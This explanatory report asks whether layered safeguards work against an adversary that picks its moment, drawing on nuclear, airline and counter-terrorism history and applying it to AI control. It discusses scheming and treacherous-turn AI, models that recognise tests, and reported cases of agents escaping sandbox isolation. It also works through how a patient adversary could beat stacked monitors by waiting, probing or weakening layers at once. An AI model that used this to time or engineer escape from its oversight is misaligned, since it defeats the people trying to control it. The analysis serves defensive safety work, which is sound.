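# Does stacking independent safeguards help against an adversary that chooses when to act?

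## Layered safeguards and an adversary that picks its moment

Defence in depth means using several safeguards against the same harm, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent it. Armies practised it first, nuclear engineers adopted it later, and companies that build advanced AI now rely on it to keep their systems from doing serious damage. The usual argument for it is that if each safeguard seldom fails, they will almost never all fail at once. This argument works well for accidents. People disagree about whether it also holds against an adversary that can study the safeguards and wait for a good moment to act. With AI, that adversary might one day be the system itself.

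### Safeguards, stacks and miss rates

A safeguard, or layer, is any measure that can block, detect or undo a harmful act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives the example of a model trained to behave safely, with filters on its inputs and outputs and monitors that watch the content. Human review of risky actions and limits on which computers an AI can reach are also safeguards.

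Safeguards form a stack when a harmful act must get past all of them. Two locks on the same door form a stack, but a lock on the front door and another on the back door do not, because a burglar needs to beat only one of them.

The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful acts that it fails to stop, and the joint miss rate of a stack is the share that every safeguard in it fails to stop. Suppose that a stack has three layers, each with a miss rate of 10%, and that 1,000 harmful acts arrive. The first layer stops 900 and lets 100 through. If the next layer stops nine in ten of those, 10 remain, and if the last does equally well, one act gets through:

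joint miss rate = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This multiplication depends on independence, the property that one safeguard's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. It is easy to overlook where the assumption comes in. The second layer's 10% is a share of all harmful acts, but the second layer only matters for the 100 acts that the first one missed, and those may be the unusually tricky ones. The formula that holds in every case is

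joint miss rate = P(layer 1 misses) × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed) × P(layer 3 misses, given that both missed)

and it reduces to the simple product only when the layers are independent. If each later layer misses half of what has already slipped past the others, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is 25 times the advertised figure, although each layer taken alone might still miss only 10%.

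Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is one in ten billion. But if they always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. Layers tend to fail together when one condition, a common cause, weakens several of them at once. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all run on one power supply.

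The arithmetic also depends on an assumption that gets less attention. A miss rate is an average over a collection of acts, made in certain ways and at certain times. Treating 0.1% as the chance that the next harmful act succeeds means assuming that the act is typical of that collection. This is often a reasonable assumption for accidents.

### From trenches to AI

Layered defense was first meant to stop a thinking opponent. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the First World War. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who got past the front line could be stopped behind it. During the Second World War, the people responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense"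 included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. They also had a backup to the backup shutdown system, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators.

Regulators applied the idea to civilian power. The NRC (2016) cites WASH-740, a 1957 study of possible reactor accidents, which held that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. According to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), the nuclear field defined the term better after the Chernobyl disaster, and INSAG-3, published in 1988, first set out the five levels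 of defence that the field now uses.

The image most people now associate with layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and leave a clear path through.

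Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people on the spot, and are mostly short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly designed alarm, may lie dormant for years. Either kind can damage more than one layer. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off successive safety systems, so one crew's decisions removed several layers that had looked separate. So even when analyzing accidents, we can't assume that the layers are independent.

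AI developers have adopted the idea of defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to it against misuse of its systems and that OpenAI lists it among its core principles. Bengio and colleagues compare it to protection against infection, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each work imperfectly but together greatly reduce the risk. They also define it as layers of *independent* safeguards, so a developer who claims to have defence in depth is also claiming independence, the property that most needs checking. The comparison with infection is limited because a virus, unlike an adversary, can't choose to wait until a safeguard is missing.

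### How an adversary differs from an accident

Risk analysts argued over this limit well before AI developers took up the idea. After 2001 the US government wanted estimates of the risk of terrorism, and many analysts reached for the methods that engineers use on reactors. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend that choice. They use the formula

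risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and C the damage it would do. A stack's joint miss rate is in effect an estimate of P(S | A). Ezell and colleagues grant that terrorists, unlike nature, adapt to defences. Their answer is to estimate the probabilities from what analysts know at present and to estimate them again when the defences change. In their view this is no different in principle from estimating the probability of an equipment failure.

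Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker differs in principle from a natural hazard, because an attacker acts on information the defender may not have. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look hopeless, the attacker will pick the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker responded to it, which an earthquake cannot do.

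Four separate powers can give an adversary an advantage over an accident, and an adversary may have some of them without the others.

An adversary may be able to *choose its method*. It can then pick the kind of harmful act that the safeguards handle worst, without having to wait for an opportunity. A stack with an excellent average record may have one weak spot, in which case the defender can learn very little from the average about how well the stack would stop such an adversary.

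An adversary may be able to choose when it acts. The holes in Reason's model open and close over time, and the timing of an accident doesn't depend on them. But an adversary that can see some of the holes can act at a moment when every safeguard in the stack would miss it. To do this, it needs information about the current state of the layers, for example that the night shift is short-staffed.

The adversary may be able to *probe*, which means trying or observing the safeguards to learn where they fail before making the real attempt. Brown and Cox give a small example in which learning more before an attack changes the best defence. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or the toll of both to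 200,000. If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should put everything into guarding against B. Now suppose the attacker can research B and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker turns to A. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Splitting becomes the better defence only because the attacker will know more by the time of the attack.

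Finally, an adversary may be able to *hold back*, making no attempt at all while the odds are poor. This is different from choosing a moment. A burglar who must have the money by Friday can choose the best hour of the week, but cannot wait for a better week. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who attacks only if the chance of success today is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* close to 1, waits longer and succeeds more often. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on 99 days out of a hundred and 90% on the remaining day. An attempt on a random day succeeds about 2% of the time. An attacker who sets *p* at 90% and can recognise the good day succeeds 90% of the time. So P(S | A) depends on the attacker's choice of *p* as well as on the defences, and the defender usually does not know *p*.

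Waiting is of little use to an adversary that cannot tell when an attempt is more likely to succeed. In this report, a "patient adversary" is one that can benefit from waiting because it can observe the safeguards, delay its attempt and choose when to act.

Not all of these powers work against the defender. An attacker who learns that no plan would succeed may never attack. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans fully has a 28% chance of finding that neither would work, in which case they do not attack. Brown and Cox call this the case with the lowest risk to the defender. This seems too optimistic given their own figures, because every attack that does come succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who tries plan B without learning anything more.

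Brown and Cox recommend modelling what the attacker might learn and choosing defences that do tolerably well across all those possibilities, rather than giving up on probabilities. On the narrower question of re-estimating probabilities after each change in the defences, their argument is stronger than that of Ezell and colleagues. Re-estimating helps only if the defender can tell what the attacker has learned in the meantime, and Ezell and colleagues themselves call it "next to impossible" to determine how far a terrorist is aware of particular defences.

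Nuclear plants face both kinds of threat at one site, and the same layers do not work equally well against both. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers that keep intruders out are not independent layers, because they all help detect or delay an intruder and so depend on a response. A wall that delays an intruder for ten minutes is of little use if no alarm has sounded or no guards are coming.

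### When the adversary is the AI

For most of the history of computing, the adversary in such a discussion was a person. AI developers still face human attackers, but a newer worry is that the AI system itself could be the adversary. Much safety research tries to prevent misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. AI control tries to keep an AI safe even if that prevention has failed and its aims are bad. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that reliably pursues its developers' aims will remain controllable, while a system that does not might still be controlled by sufficient safety measures. Bengio and colleagues describe the field of AI control as nascent. Its measures are largely layers of the kind described above, such as monitors that check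 a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A misaligned AI might misbehave openly and at once, giving its developers a chance to notice and correct it. The harder case is scheming, which Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) narrows down in steps. AIs produce falsehoods for many reasons, often ignorance. Some AIs might deceive, and some of those might deceive people about their own alignment, "pretending to be more aligned than they are". Schemers do this during training as a way to get power later.

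In an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines researchers who test an AI in a closed environment, see it behave better as it grows more capable, and take this as a reason to release it. The AI behaves well while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a short account on the research site Alignment Forum, says the turn could come when an AI becomes able either to take what it wants by force or to resist being shut down or altered.

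Bostrom adds that an AI need not have planned from the start to turn against its makers. It might sincerely try to please them because that is the only way it knows to reach its goal, until it discovers another way that they would hate. Its good behaviour until then would have involved no pretence, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect.

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI holds back until it is too strong to stop. A stack of safeguards poses a somewhat different problem, because the AI may need only one opening through them, and it could find one while it is still weak.

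All this is a hypothesis about future systems, and experts disagree widely about it. Bengio and colleagues report that some take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Those who rely on monitoring are assuming that safeguards work against an AI that is trying to get past them. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of the relevant traits and rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious flaws, chiefly that it comes from artificial set-ups. They stress that the label is not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

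To choose its moment, an AI would need to tell a test from real use, and the evidence on whether models can do this is also mixed. Uuk and colleagues judge that the evidence leans slightly against models having situational awareness, the broader trait that includes this ability, though they say more generous scoring could reverse the verdict. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. It seems safer for developers to plan as if models can recognise tests.

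### Two answers

Each added layer makes openings rarer, and OscarD notes that even a layer that is unlikely to stop an attack may delay it, raise the alarm or use up the attacker's resources. OscarD also gives the opposing argument that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. If it is capable enough, it may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, in which case the defender would have done better to build one strong layer.

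Both answers can be right about some stacks and some adversaries. Which of them fits a given case depends on several matters of fact:

- Do the layers fail together? If they do, an adversary that chooses its method can look for the acts that all of them miss.
- Does waiting pay? An adversary that holds back may get a better chance later, but it may also lose the chance it has, for instance if its developers repair a weakness or replace the system.
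- Does probing get caught? A failed trial can teach the adversary where a layer is weak, and it can also give the adversary away.
- Do new layers weaken old ones? They cost money and attention, and OscarD adds that more components mean more interactions for an attacker to exploit.
- Can tests tell whether a stack will hold? An adversary that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will leave a good record behind it, whatever it means to do later.

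## The case for stacking: each added layer makes openings rarer

One reason to stack safeguards is that any single one may fail, even one its builders trusted. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes (*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026), OpenAI concluded that isolation alone was not enough to contain its strongest models. It tightened the isolation and began monitoring its models in most of their uses.

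### What AI developers say they rely on

OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes four kinds of layer. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards assess requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones, and monitoring checks for odd behaviour so that people can step in. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm, according to a Japanese account of the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

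OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research, it does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most capable models without an internet connection, behind three nested barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

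In the next stage, employees use the model, which can reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. Isolation therefore matters much less, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers (automated filters). After public release, it adds after-the-fact investigations, which can link several accounts to one attacker. OpenAI names four kinds of layer, but it relies mainly on two or three of them at any one time.

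Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to misaligned AI. Its AI Control Roadmap, a plan for the AI agents it uses internally, is meant to give some assurance "even if alignment is imperfect" (Google DeepMind, 2026). In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, calls alignment the first line of defence and asks how to limit the harm if it fails. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* lists the other layers as ordinary security controls, system-level control and monitoring of agents' reasoning, actions and plans. DeepMind says current models have not shown the degree of strategic misalignment the plan assumes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a similar set of layers for a released model: safety measures in training,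 safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, AI control, and a trusted-access programme.

Anthropic comes closest to writing its case as a multiplication. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers monitoring of internal use, sandboxing, reviews of code changes, blocking classifiers and protection against theft of the model. An outside summary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how Anthropic combines them. For each type of misalignment, the risk is the product of three terms, which amount to how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to go unmitigated. Anthropic mostly rates these terms in words. It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", and thinks the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe if such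 misalignment does exist. An AI with this type of misalignment would most resemble a patient adversary, and Anthropic relies more on not having built one than on being able to stop it.

Several of Anthropic's ratings also depend on the assumption that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight in secret. Many of the later claims treat the lack of evidence of misalignment as a sign that misalignment is rare, which makes sense only if a misaligned model would have left evidence. If that assumption is wrong, several terms in the product are too low at once.

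### How long an adversary would have to wait

Stacking can help even against an adversary that knows everything about the layers. Suppose each layer works perfectly on 90% of days and fails completely on the other 10%. Failures are independent across layers and across days. The adversary has one means of attack, such as a stolen password. Every morning it sees which layers are down. It attacks only when all of them are, and then it always succeeds.

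Let *p* be the chance of an opening on a given day (Brown and Cox used *p* for an attacker's threshold instead). With one layer *p* is 0.1, with two it is 0.01 and with three it is 0.001. The average wait for an opening is 1/*p*, which is 10, 100 or 1,000 days. An adversary who knows that a safeguard is working still can't get past it, so three layers make the adversary wait nearly three years on average.

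But a long wait does not prevent an attack if the adversary has all the time it needs. The delay helps the defender only if the adversary might lose its means of attack while waiting. Persistence, written *q*, is the chance that an unused means of attack is still available the next day. It is below 1 if, for example, the attack relies on a stolen password that someone might change.

Let *P* be the chance that the adversary ever gets an opening. Today brings one with chance *p*. If it doesn't, the means of attack must survive until tomorrow, which has chance *q*. If it survives, the adversary is in the same position as it was this morning, with the same chance *P* of eventually getting an opening. Therefore

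*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *P*

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *q* at 0.99, the adversary has a 92% chance of getting an opening against one layer, 50% against two and 9% against three. The table gives the chances for other levels of persistence.

| Layers | Average days between openings | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.99 | *q* = 0.999 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
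| 1 | 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

The outcome depends on whether the next opening comes before the adversary loses its means of attack. When *q* is 0.99, the means of attack lasts 100 days on average. With two layers, openings also come every 100 days on average, so either event is about equally likely to come first. A third layer makes openings ten times rarer, so the adversary usually loses its means of attack before one comes.

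When *q* is exactly 1, the means of attack never goes away. An adversary that can wait for ever is then certain to get an opening eventually, whether the stack has one layer or three, so stacking alone can only delay the adversary.

Adding layers works best when the adversary is also short of time. If the means of attack lasts 1,000 days on average, a second layer lowers the adversary's chance of success only from 99% to 91%. If it lasts ten days, the same layer lowers the chance from 53% to 9%. With two layers and a means of attack that lasts 100 days, the chance is 50%. The defender can lower that to 9% by adding a third layer, or by changing passwords, software and routines often enough that the means of attack lasts only ten days. Sometimes the second option will be cheaper. How long an AI's means of attack lasts depends on other things, such as how soon its developers replace it.

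### Delay, warning and cost

Supporters of stacking also value the delay itself, since it gives the defender time to find weaknesses and build something better. In the model above, this is the same benefit counted another way. If the defender's work during those 1,000 days removes the adversary's means of attack, then *q* was below 1 all along. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the harm.

A more distinct benefit of stacking is that one layer can reveal another's failure in time for it to be repaired. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's monitors caught a failure of isolation when an agent working on a search task used a misconfigured DNS, the service that turns internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and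 a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. The agent seems to have been trying to finish its task, but an adversary could have done a great deal of damage in two and a half hours.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's argument about warning in four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of these would happen where monitors are watching, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the catastrophe. Repeated attempts make detection much more likely. If attempts are independent, a monitor that catches only 20% of them has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten, but only a 20% chance of catching an adversary that tries once. The first step is therefore the weakest of the four against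 a patient adversary, which makes no attempt until it expects to succeed.

There is also good evidence that an additional layer can catch what existing layers miss and even strengthen them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a check that Anthropic has used since June, in which its model Claude judges the safety of each conversation straight after responding. The check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

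It is harder to say how much the check adds overall. On the model Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The first two figures cover only conversations the stronger classifier caught, so they don't show how much both miss. This layer would also be of doubtful value against a misaligned AI, because the AI would be checking itself.

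Layers can also make an attack harder. If each layer requires a different trick, the adversary has to keep all its tricks working at the same time. Suppose there are three layers, and each trick independently has a 99% chance of still working the next day. Then the chance that all three still work is about 97%, and the chance of ever getting an opening falls from 9% to about 3%. In such a case, adding a layer makes openings rarer and shortens the time in which the adversary can use one.

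Defenders also have more mundane reasons to spread their effort across layers. OscarD points out that spending on one layer usually has diminishing returns, and that different layers can use people with different skills. It is also hard to prove that a safeguard is secure. Programmers can check a piece of code thoroughly and still miss a flaw, so a second layer partly protects against the defender's own mistakes in reasoning about the first.

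### Eighteen layers against an airline bomber

Airline security is an example of a large stack. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimated the chance that a terrorist organisation that had already decided to attack could bring down an American airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. They started from the 21 "layers of security" that the US Transportation Security Administration lists, dropped five that did not fit the scenario, such as hardened cockpit doors, and added two of their own, the chance that the bomb fails and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion.

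Stewart and Mueller estimated the share of attempts that each of the resulting 18 layers would disrupt. They had little data, so they mostly expressed their judgement in standard phrases and converted these to probabilities, such as 25% for "probably not" and 50% for "chances about even". They gave checkpoint screening 30%, the police and FBI 25%, passenger resistance 25%, a defective bomb 35% and the aircraft's survival 50%. Twelve of the 18 layers got 5% or less. They then assumed the layers were independent and multiplied the miss rates. On these estimates, the whole stack would disrupt 93.1% of attempts, although no single layer would disrupt more than half.

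Some of that protection comes from defective bombs and sturdy aircraft, which are not security in the usual sense. The figures imply that the other 16 layers alone would disrupt 79% of attempts. That is far more than any one of them would disrupt, but it still leaves the attacker about a one in five chance.

Stewart and Mueller model an adaptive attacker's trick by setting to zero the chance that each layer it defeats will stop the attack, then recalculating the total. In one scenario, the attackers dupe an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, which makes intelligence work, police and no-fly lists useless. The remaining layers disrupt 88.6% of attempts. But such a bomb needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it more likely to fail. If that raises the chance of a defective bomb to 50%, the total rises to 91.2%. In another scenario, an airport worker hands the bomb to a passenger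 after the checkpoint, as happened in an attack on a Somali airliner in 2016. This defeats the checkpoint, the dogs and several other layers, and the total falls to 88.3%. Stewart and Mueller conclude that it is "difficult to imagine" an adaptive terrorist changing the odds dramatically.

This argument is persuasive for tricks that defeat only a few layers. By Stewart and Mueller's own figures, an attacker who got past all 12 pre-boarding layers would still fail 77% of the time, largely because the bomb might not work or the aircraft might survive. An attacker who had also tested the bomb design until it was certain to work would fail 65% of the time. Together, these advantages would raise the chance of success from about one in 14 to about one in three.

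Stewart and Mueller's defence of independence is weaker. They argue that most of the layers don't affect each other, since a sniffer dog works the same way whether or not there is an air marshal on the plane. This seems right, but a common cause can still make such layers fail together. They also find that doubling or halving the disruption rates makes little difference to the total, and take this as a sign that dependence would make little difference either. That doesn't follow, because their calculation still treats the layers as independent after the rates change. With the same 18 rates, but with failures that coincide as much as possible, the stack would disrupt only 50% of attempts, the same as the best single layer alone.

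The rates in the analysis also stay the same from day to day. The attackers can change their method, but they never wait for a day when the checkpoint is short-staffed. Stewart and Mueller cite the absence of successful terrorist attacks on US airliners since 2001 as evidence that the risk is low. But none of 124 Islamist attacks planned in the United States over the same period targeted an airliner there. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often the layers would stop an attack, but it could be a sign that they discouraged people from trying.

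### Deterrence through lower odds

An adversary that thinks it will probably fail may not try. When Stewart and Mueller include estimates of how many attackers each layer would deter, the reduction in risk rises from 93.1% to over 98%.

An adversary that can't see which layers are down has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. If it would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are equal, this threshold is 50%, so one layer that fails 10% of the time is enough to deter the adversary. When *G* is 50 times *L*, the threshold is about 2%. One layer with a 10% failure rate is then not enough, but two independent ones are, because both fail at once only 1% of the time.

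Stacking layers works less well against an adversary that can see them. On the day of an opening it expects to succeed, so low odds on other days don't deter it. Lower odds can still deter it earlier, when it decides whether to prepare an attack. With persistence at 0.99 and three layers, it has a 9% chance of ever getting an opening, so preparing is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 11 times the cost. With one layer, the prize only has to be slightly more than the cost.

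A misaligned AI might lose almost nothing by waiting. If it would be doing ordinary work anyway, it can do that work well until an opening appears, and even a 9% chance may be worth waiting for. Deterrence adds little against such an adversary, so the stack has to work by keeping it from getting an opening.

Deterred adversaries may also go elsewhere. Stewart and Mueller think the most sensible adaptation for terrorists is to choose a target other than airliners, and they call the number of potential targets "near infinite". That shift would be a success for aviation security but perhaps would not make the public safer. Similarly, an AI that gave up on one well-guarded route might look for another that the developers had not guarded.

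### What has to be true

The case depends heavily on how strong each layer is against the particular adversary. Chris Leong makes this objection in a comment on OscarD's post, where he says that six children standing in front of a tank are not defence in depth. In the waiting-time model, three layers that each fail 10% of the time produce an opening every 1,000 days on average. Against an adversary capable enough to make each layer fail half the time, it takes ten layers to make openings that rare, and if each fails 90% of the time, it takes 66.

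OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a possible future tier of AI, called exploratory, that would be so stealthy that monitoring could not reliably detect an attempt to escape human control. A stack that depends on monitoring at every stage would then be weaker at every stage, even with the same number of layers.

In the waiting-time model, the adversary also has only one method of attack. If it had 1,000 methods, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting past all three layers today, the chance that at least one would work today would be 63%. Having many methods helps the adversary as much as having many days to wait. It can help even more when gaps are permanent, for instance when a filter always misses requests in a certain code, because the adversary can use such a gap as soon as it finds it. The model fits gaps that come and go, such as staff shortages and software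 faults, much better than permanent ones.

The layers must also be independent in their timing. They must not be weak on the same days, because a patient adversary would act on those days. Using different technology or different teams is not enough to ensure this.

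## The case against: the adversary strikes when all layers are weak

Most safeguards work better on some days than on others. Reviewers miss more when they are tired or short-staffed, and a monitor may miss more just after a change to the system it watches. Sceptics of stacking argue that an average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what a patient adversary can do.

### One bad day in fifty

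Suppose a stack has three layers. On an ordinary day, each misses 5% of harmful acts, independently of the others. But on one day in fifty something weakens all of them, such as a holiday that leaves few staff on duty, and each then misses 60%. Over a long period, the average miss rate of each layer is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 6.1%

A developer who tested each layer separately and multiplied the three average miss rates would get a joint miss rate of 0.061³, or 0.023%, which is about one act in 4,400.

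To find the true rate at a random moment, the developer would have to work out the joint miss rate for each kind of day first, and only then take the average:

0.98 × 0.05³ + 0.02 × 0.60³ = 0.44%

About one act in 225 gets through all three layers, almost 20 times the developer's figure, although the developer measured every layer correctly. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates gives too low a figure because a miss by one layer makes it more likely that the day is a bad one, when the other layers are weak too. The first layer misses 6.1% of all acts, the second misses 16% of those that got past the first, and the third misses 46% of those that got past both. Bad days make up 2% of the calendar but account for 97% of the acts that get through.

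An adversary that can recognise a bad day and wait for it succeeds with probability 0.60³, or 21.6%. This is about 950 times the developer's figure, and the adversary waits only 50 days on average.

The adversary doesn't need to recognise bad days perfectly. Suppose it relies on a sign that appears on 80% of bad days and 5% of ordinary ones. About three-quarters of the days with the sign are then ordinary, but an attempt on a day with the sign still succeeds 5.3% of the time, 12 times as often as an attempt at a random moment.

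The stack can still deter some adversaries when all layers are weak, because an attempt fails nearly four times in five. But an attempt is then worthwhile if the gain from success is more than 3.6 times the loss from failure. At a random moment, the gain would have to be more than 224 times the loss.

How much a fourth layer helps depends on how it performs on bad days. If it weakens along with the others, the adversary's chance of getting past every layer on a bad day falls only from 21.6% to 13%. If it keeps its 5% miss rate every day, the chance falls to 1.1%.

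| Stack | Product of average miss rates | True rate at a random moment | Rate on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.023% | 0.44% | 21.6% |
| Three layers and a fourth with the same weakness | 0.0014% | 0.26% | 13% |
| Three layers and a fourth that always misses 5% | 0.0011% | 0.022% | 1.1% |

A developer who looked only at average miss rates would see almost no difference between the two options for the fourth layer. But on a bad day, six more layers with the shared weakness would be needed to match the single steady one. The example is therefore evidence against stacking layers that weaken together, but not against all stacking.

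It also supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that researchers often prefer a safety technique whose failures are largely unrelated to those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. A fourth layer that missed 20% of acts every day would have an average miss rate more than three times that of the other layers. Yet it would cut the adversary's chance of success on a bad day to 4.3%, while the layer with the lower average miss rate would cut it only to 13%.

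Chris Leong, in the comments on OscarD's essay, finds it odd to speak of defence in depth when a few layers provide most of the protection. That is the case here on a bad day, when the three original layers together stop fewer than four in five acts and the steady layer stops 19 in 20 of the rest.

### Adversaries that cause the bad day

In the example, the adversary has to wait for a day when all the layers are weak. A capable adversary may be able to cause one, and then even layers that normally fail independently may not be enough. Measurements of how often layers fail together usually come from periods when nobody was trying to make that happen.

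Independence protects the defender very well against an adversary that has to wait for the layers to weaken, but hardly at all against one that can weaken them itself. Suppose the three layers have their bad days independently, each on one day in fifty. Multiplying their average miss rates is now correct, and gives a joint miss rate of 0.023% at a random moment. An adversary that waited for all three layers to be weak at once would wait 125,000 days on average, or more than 340 years. But if it could weaken each layer at will, it could attack tomorrow with a 21.6% chance of success.

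*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a RAND study of how armed groups in four conflicts responded to new defences, describes a real case of this kind. At one point the security forces had three bomb-disposal teams in Belfast. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland for about 30 years, overwhelmed them by planting more than three bombs at a time or, more often, by mixing several bombs with many hoaxes. The teams were as skilled as before, but they had to treat every hoax as if it might be real and could no longer reach every bomb in time. An AI company could be open to the same tactic if its human review and incident response depend on the same few people.

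RAND sorts the groups' responses into four kinds, which often overlap:

- They changed how they operated. When security forces used profiles to pick out likely attackers, groups in all four conflicts sent people who did not fit the profile.
- They changed their equipment. Hamas and the Provisional IRA turned to mortars, which could strike from above targets that had strong defences on the ground.
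- They went where the defence was not. Jemaah Islamiyah, a group active in Southeast Asia, moved money through countries with looser financial controls.
- They attacked the defence itself. In 1992 the Provisional IRA badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a bomb weighing thousands of pounds.

Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018) add in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* that attackers may put up with a defence's effects or reorganise to offset them.

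The groups could sometimes beat a defence without understanding it. When the Provisional IRA's bombs stopped going off as planned, its members had no practical way to find out why, so they tried one change after another until the bombs worked again. A defender who keeps the details of a safeguard secret can make this trial and error slower and more expensive, but can't count on preventing it.

Adapting often strained the Provisional IRA, though. RAND quotes a senior member who said that the technology used against the group had brought it almost to a standstill. Larger bombs defeated stronger walls, but they also harmed people whose support the group wanted. The strain was greatest on the small, isolated cells in Britain, which had fewer people to spare than the organisation in Northern Ireland.

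RAND treats a defence as effective for a window of time before attackers adapt, and notes that the window can shrink or close if one group of attackers can copy another's solution. Jackson (2009), in *Technology Strategies for Homeland Security*, describes the contest as coevolution, with each side trying to shape what the other does. On this view, a safeguard's miss rate depends partly on how recently the defender introduced it. A stack whose layers are all several years old may therefore be much weaker than its early test results suggest.

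This evidence is limited because the groups RAND studied kept up long campaigns and may have been better at adapting than groups that the same defences stopped early. Most of the examples are also changes of method, target or equipment, so they give more support to the sceptics' claim that adversaries adapt than to the claim that they wait.

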